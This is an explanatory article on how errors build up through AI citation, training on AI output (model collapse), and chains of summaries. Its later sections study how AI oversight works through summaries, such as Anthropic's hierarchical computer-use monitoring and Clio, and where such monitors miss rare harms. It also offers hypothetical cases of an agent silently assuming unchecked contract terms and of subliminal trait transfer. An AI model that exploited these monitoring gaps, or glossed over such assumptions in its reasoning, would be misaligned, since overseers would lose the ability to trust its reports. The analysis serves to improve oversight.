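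KPMG withdrew its AI report in June 2026. In comments to the *Financial Times*, the bank UBS, Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways and Britain's National Health Service disputed the report's account of how they use AI (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool produced the case studies and citations, reasoning that a person would not alter titles so consistently. How much AI was involved remains unconfirmed, according to the AI Incident Database's entry on the report (2026).

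By the time the report was withdrawn, trade publications and a major Czech newspaper had repeated some of its claims, and GPTZero printed conversations in which ChatGPT and Gemini cited it. One repeated claim was that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. A KPMG survey of chief executives from the same month put a similar figure at 71%. The case shows that errors spread, but it does not show whether they grew, because GPTZero did not compare the wording from one publication to the next.

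### A paper that nobody wrote

Late in 2025, while working as a journal editor, the education researcher Ben Williamson received a manuscript that credited him with a 2021 article he had never written, "Education governance and datafication" (Williamson, 2026, *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*). He searched Google Scholar and found that a growing number of papers treat it as a real source, according to an editors' summary in Digital Humanities Now (2026).

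A later analysis of the same phantom article, Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, found that such references recombine real authors, journals, dates and keywords. This makes it harder to tell how a false reference spreads. Simkin and Roychowdhury could treat a shared misprint as a sign of copying, but two authors who cite the same phantom article may each have asked a chatbot that put the same plausible pieces together. In that case, the matching references were invented separately, and neither went around the search loop as a copied reference would have.

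Invented references are still rare in the fields where researchers have counted them. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports a manual check of 464 suspicious references in papers on computing education. The researchers confirmed that 30 of them, in 14 papers, were invented. All 30 were in the most recent part of the collection. The number at the field's largest conference rose sharply between 2025 and 2026. The researchers counted only references they could prove false, so the true number may be higher. Fortune (2026) reported that invented references also passed peer review at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

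Tay (2025) points out in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that phantom references were common before chatbots existed, and that people have long copied citations from one another's reference lists.

Newer models can search the web, which helps reduce invented references, according to Digital Humanities Now. But search offers weak protection against a phantom article that published papers already cite. A model that looks up Williamson's article may find several of these papers, which make the article look real.

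### A chatbot that cites an AI encyclopedia

In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI. A few months later, the *Guardian* asked GPT-5.2, then ChatGPT's latest model, more than a dozen questions, and it cited Grokipedia nine times, according to Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk's Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*. The questions covered topics such as salaries in an Iranian paramilitary force and the life of the historian Richard Evans. Claude's answers have also included material from Grokipedia, according to heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia*.

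The citations appeared mainly on obscure or sensitive topics, as Rahul M (2026) notes in *Is Wikipedia's End Near?*. A search on such a topic may find few other pages, so one wrong entry can strongly influence the answer. But the *Guardian* chose its own questions, and nine citations in a small test are weak evidence of how often ordinary users receive such answers.

The AI encyclopedia's first entry on the researcher Renée DiResta said that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta says that this is false and that the entry relied on a political commentator. The same claim had also entered the Congressional record through a writer's testimony. People therefore made and repeated the error first, and the encyclopedia then gave it a new source that looked more neutral. A chatbot that cites such an entry repeats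 the error again, although DiResta does not report that one did so in her case.

### How a scanning error got into language models

An error can also reach later AI through training data. "Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it in stages:

1. Someone scanned two biology papers from the 1950s. The software read across the gap between two columns and joined "vegetative" to "electron microscopy".
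2. In 2017 and 2019, the phrase appeared in two papers from Iran, probably through mistranslation. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique.
3. Language models learned the phrase from web pages, most likely through Common Crawl, a huge public collection of them.
4. During the 2020s, the phrase became more frequent. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained it.

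Snoswell and colleagues tested when models had learned the phrase by giving them passages from the original papers to complete. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce it, but GPT-3 consistently did. The later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it.

The test shows only that models could have written the phrase in the later papers. People can also copy or mistranslate it, and investigators treat such odd phrases as a sign of paper mills (businesses that sell fake research), according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*.

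The error will be hard to remove. A website can correct a page, and the next search will find the corrected version, but a trained model keeps what it learned from the old one. Developers could filter the phrase out of future training data, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also remove articles that explain the mistake.

### Why repeated training loses variety

The nonsense phrase became more common, but most unusual content becomes rarer when models train on earlier models' output. A small statistical example shows why. Its "model" is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with only two adjustable numbers, the center μ and the variance σ², which measures how widely the values spread.

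Start with 100 real values from a normal distribution. Fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the center and variance that make those 100 values most probable. Draw 100 new values from the fitted curve, discard the old ones, fit again, and repeat. For n values x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub> with average x̄, the fitted variance is

σ̂² = (1/n) Σ (x<sub>i</sub> − x̄)²

The average x̄ lies in the middle of the sample, so the values are a little closer to it than to the true center μ. The exact difference is

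(1/n) Σ (x<sub>i</sub> − x̄)² = (1/n) Σ (x<sub>i</sub> − μ)² − (x̄ − μ)²

On average, the first term on the right equals σ² and the second equals σ²/n. The expected variance of the fitted curve is therefore

(1 − 1/n) σ² = 0.99 σ²

The expected variance falls by 1% each generation, so after 100 generations it is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, of the original. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove the general form of this relationship for data with many dimensions.

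The typical chain loses even more variance than the average, because a few chains that happen to widen pull the average up. After 100 generations, half of such chains have less than about 13% of their variance left. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n would remove the expected 1% loss, but the median would still fall to about 36%, because random changes multiply. For example, a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves 99%.

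The center of the curve also drifts, so the last model's curve is off-center as well as too narrow. After 100 generations, the center is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation (the square root of the variance) away from the true center.

The loss is greatest among rare values. Suppose a chain has kept 37% of its variance and its center has not moved. The share of values more than three original standard deviations from the center drops from one in 370 to fewer than one in a million. The share within one original standard deviation, where values are most common, grows from 68% to 90%.

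Words and facts can disappear completely. If an expression occurs in one of every 1,000 documents and the next model learns from 1,000 documents by the previous one, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. A model that learns only from those documents cannot bring it back. Xie and Hu (2026) explain in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that in the simplest version of such a loop, only one outcome eventually remains, and the probability that it is a given outcome equals that outcome's original share. Cui and Yu's coin-flip chains follow the same rule.

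A real model adds errors of its own. Xie and Hu list three sources of error that accumulate over generations. A finite sample misses rare content, a model may be unable to represent some patterns exactly, and its training may not find the best fit. Developers also often lower the temperature setting when generating text, which removes some unusual wording before the text reaches the next model.

### Keeping the old data

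A 2023 paper that introduced the term "model collapse" and a 2024 article in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues made the danger widely known. Turgeman and Tirer cite the *Nature* article for the finding that models can drift without limit when each generation is trained only on the output of the one before. Developers rarely train models this way, because older web pages and books remain available when a new model comes out.

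Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that the damage stays limited if each generation keeps all earlier data and adds the new AI text to it. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, call this result a "pleasant surprise". Keeping the earlier data works even when nobody can tell the real data from the AI data.

The example with the bell curve shows where the π²/6 comes from. The original 100 values put the estimated center off by an expected squared distance of σ²/n. The second batch of 100 values adds its own random error, but it makes up only half of the data, so its error counts for a quarter as much. The third batch makes up a third of the data and counts for a ninth. The total is at most

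(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = (σ²/n) × π²/6

which is 1.64 times the error from the original data. If each generation had discarded the old data, every term would have had nearly the same weight as the first for many generations, and the total would have kept growing.

After 100 generations, a chain that keeps its data has an expected variance of 98% of the original, compared with 37% for a chain that doesn't. The typical error in the center is 0.13 standard deviations instead of 0.8. Turgeman and Tirer prove a similar limit for data with many dimensions, where the squared error in the center never exceeds twice its starting value. Without new real data, that error also never reaches zero, because the AI-generated data contain no new information about the original.

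### What counts as collapse?

Whether the chain that keeps its data has collapsed depends on the definition of collapse. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) argues that researchers often disagree because they mean different things by "model collapse". Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions, and *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several of them. The table applies four of the eight to the bell curve.

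| Definition of collapse | Old data discarded | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|
| The error grows catastrophically | Yes | No |
| The error is larger at all than with the real data alone | Yes | Yes, by up to 64% |
| Additional data no longer help as much as real data would | Yes | Yes |
| Rare content disappears | Yes | Hardly |

Other definitions concern whole categories that vanish or blend together, and output that has no basis in the original data.

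*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which compares the model with one that had the same amount of data, all of it real. After 100 generations, the chain that keeps its data has 10,000 values, of which 100 are real. If all 10,000 were real, the squared error in the center would be about 160 times smaller. By this definition the chain has collapsed, although its error hardly changed after the first few generations.

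The definition also matters for the most pessimistic result. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) conclude that mixing in real data does not generally prevent collapse unless the AI share of the data shrinks toward zero. They also find that larger models are generally affected more when the AI data differ substantially from the real data. In their analysis, AI data come from a distribution that deviates from the real one, and adding more of such data does not remove the bias. In the bell-curve example, by contrast, the errors of each generation are random, so they largely average out if the old data stay in use.

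Schaeffer and colleagues object to a common reading of earlier proofs, that stability requires a constant share of real data. One such proof showed only that a constant share is sufficient. If every generation adds the same amount of AI data to a growing pool, the real share falls toward zero, but the error stays within limits.

### How much human data is enough?

Newer work asks what happens when some real data keep arriving, as they do on the web. Turgeman and Tirer let each generation receive a batch of new data in which real and AI values are mixed without labels. Let α<sub>t</sub> be the AI share of batch t, n<sub>t</sub> its size, and N<sub>t+1</sub> the size of the whole pool after its arrival. The estimates approach the truth if and only if the sum

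Σ<sub>t</sub> (1 − α<sub>t</sub>) × n<sub>t</sub> / N<sub>t+1</sub>

grows without limit. Each term is the new real data as a share of everything collected so far. Any constant share of real data in the batches meets this condition, even 1%.

The estimates can also approach the truth when the share of real data falls over time, provided it falls slowly enough. With batches of equal size, they still do so if the share falls like 1/ln t, which leaves about 11% at batch 10,000, but not if it falls like 1/√t, which leaves 1% at that point. In the second case, the terms of the series shrink so quickly that their sum levels off, and some error remains forever.

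Even if the model eventually becomes accurate, the error may fall too slowly for this to be useful. If AI data make up less than half of each batch, the error falls about as fast as it would with real data alone. Above half, it falls much more slowly. To halve the squared error, the pool must grow 32-fold when 90% of the new data are AI data, and by a factor of 10<sup>15</sup> when 99% are. In Turgeman and Tirer's example with 20 starting values and batches of ten, the error with 90% AI data rose by 25% before it began to fall.

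Labels that identify AI data would therefore be valuable. In the same example, with a million values and an AI share of 90% to 95%, using a perfect detector to discard all AI data would have reduced the squared error about a thousandfold, but no such detector exists for web text.

Turgeman and Tirer also trained a small image generator repeatedly on a mixture of real and generated pictures. Its images became better than the first version's whenever some real pictures were added, but not otherwise. But when most pictures were AI-made, the improvement stopped after a while. The theory does not predict this, and they suggest that their simple training method may be responsible.

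Other results depend on stronger conditions. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) studied maximum likelihood estimation for a wide range of models, with AI data accumulating across generations. Under standard assumptions, the models avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, provided that the samples are large enough for the number of generations. Without those assumptions, they constructed cases in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. They describe these cases as artificial, but the cases show that a method that works well on real data can still collapse when its own output is added to its training data.

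In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) conclude that models need more human data than earlier work implied. The earlier work measured the distance between distributions in a way that makes almost any two look close when there are many possible outcomes, so they use a measure that keeps distributions with nothing in common far apart. Their model also allows for a lasting training error in every generation, which the bell-curve example lacks.

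Their formula requires the ratio of human to AI data to be greater than 2/δ² at a temperature of 1, where δ is the probability of the rarest outcome in the human data. If that probability is 1%, the training data must have more than 20,000 human items for every AI item. A language model's vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, some of them far rarer than 1%, so no developer could meet this requirement. But it is a sufficient condition, like the one Schaeffer and colleagues discuss, and it does not show that a smaller share of human data would fail.

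The results so far do not establish what percentage of AI text is safe in the training data of real language models. Turgeman and Tirer note that generative models have continued to improve dramatically while the web filled with AI text, so severe collapse has not occurred in practice. This is weaker evidence that models have kept rare content, which can shrink while a model's overall performance rises.

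Models also train on other models' output. Wu, Zhou and Su represent this as a network, with an arrow from each data source to each model trained on it. A source is stable if it does not change, as with human data or a model that is no longer being trained. Suppose model A trains only on its own output, and model B trains on A's output and a stable source. In their analysis, A collapses, and so does B, because A's growing errors keep reaching it. A third model that trains only on stable sources does not collapse, and neither does a fourth that trains on the third's output.

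### How summary chains differ

Rare content also disappears first when models summarize summaries, and a count can hide the loss both there and in training on AI output. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained an image generator for six rounds on pictures of clothing and accessories. Each round mixed new real pictures with AI pictures, some of which they had randomly altered. After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The alterations had pushed other items into the category and moved typical bags away from its center. Similarly, key words in the chained medical abstracts remained after the findings they described were gone.

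Access to original text also stops the loss in summary chains, but the text must contain the missing facts. In training, any new human text of the same kind helps, because the model is estimating overall patterns. If a summary drops the number of patients in a trial, only that trial's report or another text that gives the number can restore it. The closest equivalent to keeping the old training data is to pass the original document along with each summary.

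The formulas for model collapse do not apply to summary chains, because summarizing does not change a model's parameters. The 1% loss per generation comes from estimating a curve from 100 random values. Summaries lose details because the instructions call for a shorter text and because of the model's own tendencies, so their rate of loss has to be measured in experiments with summaries. The model is also as capable at the tenth summary as it was at the first, so it can still write a good summary if someone gives it the original, whereas a model that never learned a rare fact needs new training or an outside source.

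Training can also pass on traits that no reader would notice in the data. Xie and Hu describe experiments on "subliminal learning", in which a model with a preference for owls produced data unrelated to owls. A second model trained on that data acquired the preference, even after researchers had filtered the data. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same base model. A person can find a dropped hedge or a changed number by comparing a summary with its source, but would not have noticed the preference by reading this training data.

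## What can an overseer miss by reading only AI summaries?

An overseer who reads only summaries can miss a warning that appeared once, a pattern made up of details too small to report, or an error that an earlier summary introduced. Published checks of monitoring summaries mostly measure how well the summaries describe ordinary activity, so they are weak evidence of how well summaries report rare events. But summaries also help people find problems that nobody would otherwise have found, because without them most of the record would usually go unread.

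One police officer's body camera can record several hours per shift, and a mid-size department can collect tens of thousands of recordings a year, according to *OmniEye* (2026). AI companies have far more to review. Users send AI assistants millions of messages a day, and a single agent task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots.

### Summarizing a book in layers

Tree summarization makes a very long text readable by summarizing its parts, then summarizing those summaries, until only one is left. OpenAI ran an early large test of it on books. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, wanted to help people judge AI work that would take too long to check directly. Their model, a version of GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, while the books it trained on averaged more than 100,000 words. The process worked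 like this:

1. Software cut the book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens each.
2. The model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens. It also saw its own summaries of earlier passages.
3. Software joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarized each group. This left about 20 summaries.
4. The model summarized those in groups of up to eight, and usually needed one more round to produce a single summary of at most 384 tokens.

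Information in the book therefore had to be kept at each of four steps to reach the final summary, which was at most about 1/300 as long as the book.

The tree saved human work because people could train the model by writing and comparing summaries of short inputs instead of whole books. Reading a whole book took a person more than 12 hours on average and writing a summary took another hour, which together was over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks in the tree.

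For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the model had seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and just over 15% received a 5. Some human summaries received the same scores, but the model's were significantly worse on average.

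Ratings of whole-book summaries were also well below ratings of any single step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulated as summaries were summarized again. This explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of ratings used different standards. People who rated a single step compared the summary only with its direct input, while the final raters had read the book. A summary that faithfully repeated an earlier mistake could therefore score well at its own step and badly at the end. The study also had no control summary of the same length made directly from the book, because the model could not take in a whole book.

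The same choice of standard kept the human supervisors from noticing mistakes made lower in the tree. People also agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so human feedback became less reliable higher in the tree. Wu and colleagues thought letting people consult the original text when an input was confusing might help, but they did not test this.

Some errors arose because the model was given too little text at once. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance. The model, given only that passage, called it a marriage proposal. Other summaries missed the main point, such as one of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* that did not mention he had been president.

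Wu and colleagues also describe a loss that could occur even if every summary were accurate. Small signs of love or resentment may run through a whole novel, but if each is too minor for a chapter summary, the theme disappears from the final summary. An agent's log can contain the same kind of pattern. If an agent pays a small avoidable fee in each of 500 sessions, a good summary of any one session might reasonably leave it out, and the person paying the bill would never see the total in the summaries.

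One of their smaller experiments suggests that many details disappear because the model isn't told they will matter. The researchers used the final summaries to try to answer 100 questions about books and film scripts, and judged only ten clearly answerable. When they included the question in the instructions at every step of the tree, the number rose to 29. An overseer can do the same for a known risk, but has to rerun the whole tree for each new question. This doesn't help with problems nobody has thought to ask about.

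### How Anthropic monitors use through summaries

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Ordinary safety classifiers judge one interaction at a time, which made them poorly suited to some of the risks. A request to click a button might be part of a software test or a scheme to inflate advertising figures, and the difference may show only across many requests.

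*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, described Anthropic's approach in February 2025. A model first summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens, covering what the user wanted and what happened. A second summary then combines up to hundreds of these, usually from one user, and describes the types of use and possible harms. It cites representative interactions so that staff can check the originals. The model also assigns a level of harm, which determines what people review.

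Anthropic's Clio system looks for patterns across many users (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A model writes a short summary of each conversation, and software groups similar summaries. The model then reads a sample of the summaries in each group, names the group, and arranges the groups under broader headings. An analyst normally sees the group names rather than the conversations.

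Examples in the Clio paper show how much detail each layer removes. One person asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while adapting a language model. At the lowest level, the conversation is in a group about language model development. At the highest, it is under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", along with a question about what is metaphysically real. In another example, the first summary slightly overgeneralized a request for a caption about video marketing, describing it as a request about digital marketing.

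Anthropic checked different parts of these systems in different ways.

| What Anthropic checked | What it was compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of single computer-use interactions | The original interactions, read by staff | 96% accurate enough to judge harm; 98% complete enough |
| Summaries of a user's overall activity | Cited interactions and a random sample, if the summary suggested a violation | "Highly reliable", with no rate given |
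| Clio's topic groups | The known topics of 19,476 artificial chats | 94% in the right category, against 5% for guessing |
| A model's concern scores for Clio's groups | How often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged those groups | Correlation of 0.71 |

The first check is the most convincing, because people compared summaries with originals. Sumers and colleagues do not say how many summaries the staff rated. Newer models may do better than the 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that wrote them, but even a small failure rate matters when a second summary builds on hundreds of first ones. If 2% are seriously incomplete, a report based on 300 interactions draws on six such summaries on average. Summaries rated "mostly" complete also passed, and a missing detail that is minor in one interaction may be important when it recurs in 300.

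The check on overall activity summaries is better at finding false alarms than missed harms. Reviewers began with the summary and opened the original interactions if they agreed that it pointed to a possible violation. Suppose 20 of 1,000 accounts are doing something harmful, and the summaries of 12 of them show it. If reviewers open and confirm those 12 but nobody opens the other 988, the system appears to have caught every harmful account, although it missed eight. Tests with accounts known to be harmful can reveal such misses, but only for the kinds of harm the testers thought to include.

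Clio's 94% score measures how well it recovers the general distribution of topics. If only one of the 19,476 test chats had contained a sign of serious danger, misclassifying it would have lowered the score by about 0.005 percentage points. The test chats were also generated from a list of categories, so they probably had clearer topics than many real conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behavior, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and that it cannot prove that something did not happen.

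The last check compares two automated judgments. Agreement suggests that they respond to similar things, but both could miss the same conversation.

Evaluators face the same problem when they have a model read the transcripts of an agent's test runs. To find out what the model misses, they have to read some of the transcripts it didn't flag as well as the ones it did.

### When users see a summary of the reasoning

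Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people may read it to see how the model reached its conclusion. Some products return only a summary of that reasoning. In tests for *Remembered as Brief* (2026), Gemini and Luna returned summaries, while DeepSeek returned the full text.

Suppose a model comparing two contracts writes in its reasoning, "The second file will not open, so I will assume its terms match the first." The summary might be "Compared the terms of both contracts." A lawyer reading the full reasoning would stop there and fix the file, but one reading only the summary would trust the answer more than if the model had given no explanation.

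This example is invented, so it does not show how often this happens in real products. The accuracy figures in the table above do not apply to summaries of reasoning. Users cannot measure the rate because they do not have the full reasoning to compare with the summaries. An outside researcher who studies a model's reasoning through such a product also sees only a summary.

### One warning in a large log

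Suppose an agent spends a week moving a hospital's appointment records to a new system. It notes in one sentence of its log that 212 records did not match after copying, then carries on. A model summarizes each work session, then each day, then the week, and a manager reads only the weekly report.

Assume the warning has a 0.9 chance of getting into the session summary. If it does, it has a 0.7 chance of getting into the daily summary, where it competes with the day's other events, and then a 0.5 chance of getting into the weekly report. The chance that the manager sees it is

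0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315

or about 32%. Improving the weakest layer helps most. Raising the last figure from 0.5 to 0.9 would bring the total to 57%, while making the session summaries perfect would bring it to only 35%. A manager who read the session summaries instead of the weekly report would have a 90% chance of seeing the warning, but would have much more to read.

A weekly report without any warning is therefore weak evidence that nothing went wrong. If one project in ten has a problem like this, and the summaries never invent one, the probability of a problem after a clean report is

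(0.1 × 0.685) / (0.1 × 0.685 + 0.9) = 0.07

The report has reduced the manager's risk from 10% to 7%.

An average faithfulness score would not reveal the missing warning. If the log supports all 40 claims in the weekly report, the report scores 100% even without the warning. Counting omissions helps only slightly if every fact has equal weight. In a log with 1,000 facts, omitting the warning lowers the share of facts kept by 0.1 percentage points, the same as omitting the time a routine copy finished.

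A manager needs something very different from a description of a typical week. The manager already expects most of what happens in a routine project, so reading about it changes no decisions. In information theory, an event with probability p carries −log<sub>2</sub> p bits of information, so an event with a 99% chance carries about 0.01 bits and one with a chance of one in 1,000 carries about 10. A summarizer that describes a typical week will favor the likely events, and chains of summaries tend to lose caveats and isolated details early.

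An AI summarizer also has to choose what to keep before anyone knows which details will matter. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) measured the effect of this in simulated searches of ten households. A robot picked the right room first 85% of the time when it had the complete history of its sightings, compared with 76% and 77% with two memory systems that held only written summaries. Adding the history to the 76% system raised its score to 84%, but adding summaries to the complete history made no measurable difference.

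An omission does less harm when the reader knows about it. In *Remembered as Brief*, models answered a user who wanted things kept simple and whom the system remembered as anxious and fond of short answers. Gemini's answers left out information critical to the user's decision at a rate of 0.68, and did so without saying so at a rate of 0.54. A one-line instruction never to leave out such information cut the silent omissions to 0.05, but the total fell only to 0.58, because Gemini mostly added a notice that something was missing instead of supplying it. A line saying that the report leaves out some error messages would still help a hospital manager much more than silence, because it would give them a reason to open the log.

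Recurring problems are much easier to catch. If ten separate projects each produced such a warning and the losses were independent, there would be about a 2% chance that none reached a weekly report. The manager would learn that the problem existed but would still miss about seven of the ten cases. But if one model wrote all the summaries and consistently treated this kind of message as unimportant, all ten could be lost.

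### A summary can change what a reviewer remembers

People who have seen the original may still fail to catch a bad summary of it, because misleading information they receive after an event can change how they later remember that event. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect.

A study of police reports suggests that AI-generated text can have this effect. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026), Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and examined how an AI-generated report affected their memory of it a day later. According to the researchers' conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), errors in such a report could distort what people remembered and how they saw the incident. The researchers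 tried two safeguards, including having people actively review the report, but both gave only partial protection.

Confidence doesn't reliably protect against errors either. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) showed people a short video of a robbery and had them write witness statements with help from GPT. Studio for Narrative Spaces' *GenAI Shapes Eyewitness Recall* reports that, among people who used GPT without special guidance, those who thought they had understood the event more clearly were more likely to trust its output. One might have hoped for the opposite, since a confident witness has more reason to correct a mistake.

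People who distrust AI can still underestimate how much it influences them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants who saw AI summaries alongside user reviews said they preferred the reviews, but the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as they ranked it that way.

These results weaken a common form of human review, in which someone looks at the original, reads the AI's summary and signs off. The sign-off may seem to reflect two independent readings even when the summary has partly changed the reviewer's memory of the original. A reviewer who writes down the main events before opening the summary at least has a record it cannot change. Anthropic's reviewers read the summary before the original interactions. In that order, a reviewer may read an ambiguous request differently because the summary has led them to expect a certain kind of misuse.

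### What overseers would miss without summaries

It is unfair to compare a summary with a careful reading of the full record when nobody has time for that reading. If the hospital manager could read only 2% of the log, chosen at random, they would have a 2% chance of finding the warning. The weekly report gives them a 32% chance, despite the losses at all three layers.

Summaries can also reveal things that a careful reader of individual records would miss. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found that they were working together to produce spam, and removed them. In computer-use monitoring, the summarizer flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its list of harms did not explicitly cover.

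Anthropic also used Clio to find mistakes in its other safeguards. Its classifiers had flagged harmless conversations about résumés and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* creatures, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules prohibited. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each, which is far cheaper than any human review could be.

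In each of these cases, people used the summary to decide where to look, then examined the evidence. Tamkin and colleagues describe Clio's output as a source of leads that need further checking, and Anthropic did not automatically restrict accounts based on Clio's groups alone. A summary error that leads a reviewer to a harmless conversation wastes some time, but an error that hides a problem is much worse, because the reviewer moves on to the next account.

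## What slows or stops the build-up?

Summarizing the original each time is the surest way to stop errors from building up, because each summary then has only its own mistakes. When that isn't possible every time, precise instructions, a low temperature, evidence stored beside each claim, and independent checks can slow the build-up. Some of these remedies have experimental support, while others rest mainly on reasoning.

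### Going back to the original

With a survival rate of s = 0.95 per step, a chain keeps only 36% of the facts after 20 steps. If the model writes every summary from the original instead, the expected share stays at 95%.

A pipeline can also return to the original only every r steps. No summary is then more than r steps from the source, so the expected share never falls below s<sup>r</sup>. For s = 0.95, returning every five steps keeps at least 77%, and returning every two steps keeps at least 90%. For a model with s = 0.99, returning every ten steps is enough to keep at least 90%.

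In two of the experiments described earlier, the controls used this design and did better than the chains. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected direct summaries, and a model in Liu's games wrote notes from the full record.

The main drawback is the amount of reading. Suppose an agent's record grows by 5,000 tokens between summaries and each summary is 500 tokens long. The table compares three designs over 20 summaries, and its last column gives the lowest expected share of old facts for s = 0.95.

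| What the model reads | Total tokens read | Most steps from the source | Lowest share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous summary and new material | 109,500 | 20 | 36% |
| The same, but the full record every fifth time | 337,500 | 5 | 77% |
| The full record every time | 1,050,000 | 1 | 95% |

Returning to the source does not save details that the model usually drops at the first step. For example, a model that reread Ghafouri and Ferrara's library story each time would probably still drop about half of the hedges and claims from every summary.

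### Merging summaries together with source passages

A model may also do poorly when it summarizes a very long original all at once. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) tested a compromise for tree summarization, in which the model sees source passages again whenever it merges summaries. They used two Llama 3.1 models on 151 sets of US court documents and 194 recent books, which averaged more than 130,000 tokens each.

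The model first summarized pieces of 8,000 tokens. For each summary, the system selected source passages of about the same total length in one of three ways. A trained extractor picked important sentences, a search program looked for passages that resembled the summary, or the model cited numbered passages. At the next level, the model merged either the summaries and their passages or the passages alone.

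Ou and Lapata then checked summaries of one novel by hand, claim by claim. The larger model had written the summaries, and the extractor had chosen the passages.

| Method | Correct | Contradicts the book | Not in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries merged with passages beside them | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| One direct summary of the book | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Summaries merged alone | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
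| Passages merged alone | 48.8% | 23.3% | 27.9% |

The 14-point gain over plain merging may amount to only a few claims, since the percentages would fit summaries of 22 claims each, with 16 correct in one and 13 in the other. Across all the documents, summaries that added passages from the extractor also scored higher in an automatic comparison with expert-written summaries, but by only 1.4 to 3.4 points out of 100.

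The direct summary did no better than plain merging on this novel, and across all the books, direct summaries matched the expert summaries less closely. This may be partly because the system cut off text beyond the model's 128,000-token limit. Newer models handle long inputs better, so a designer should test direct summaries again before building a tree of summaries.

Adding passages roughly doubles the model's input at each merge. Replacing the summaries with passages also works poorly. Ou and Lapata inspected summaries built from passages alone and found casual dialogue and scene descriptions instead of the main events.

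### Limiting how much the model rewrites

Lowering the temperature makes a model's wording less variable. Mohamed and colleagues tested five temperatures with Llama 3.1 8B by repeatedly translating 30 news articles into French and back. At a temperature near zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. Accuracy fell fastest at 1.0, the temperature Ghafouri and Ferrara used for their chains.

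This takes no extra computing, but a stable text can still contain errors. Once a round returns a text unchanged, a model that always picks the most probable token will keep returning it, including any mistakes from the first two rounds. Running the model again on the same input will repeat those mistakes too, so the second result is not an independent check. French was also the easiest language for this model, and the test did not include Thai, where the damage had been much worse.

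Mohamed and colleagues also compared three translation instructions. In the shortest, they just asked the model for a translation. In the next, they told it to preserve all the meaning, and in the longest, they also told it not to add, omit or change any detail. The text stayed more accurate as the instructions got stricter.

*Faithful, Not Corrective* found something similar for work briefs. With an instruction to convey every fact and keep numbers, names and codes word for word, the strong model kept all 12 facts in every brief over six steps. The weak model kept 82%, more than in any other format tested.

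By contrast, when Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce inaccuracies, most of the models overgeneralized more. The tasks differed, but an instruction to copy the numbers specifies an action, unlike a general warning about accuracy. Instructions to keep everything are also of limited use when the text has to get shorter.

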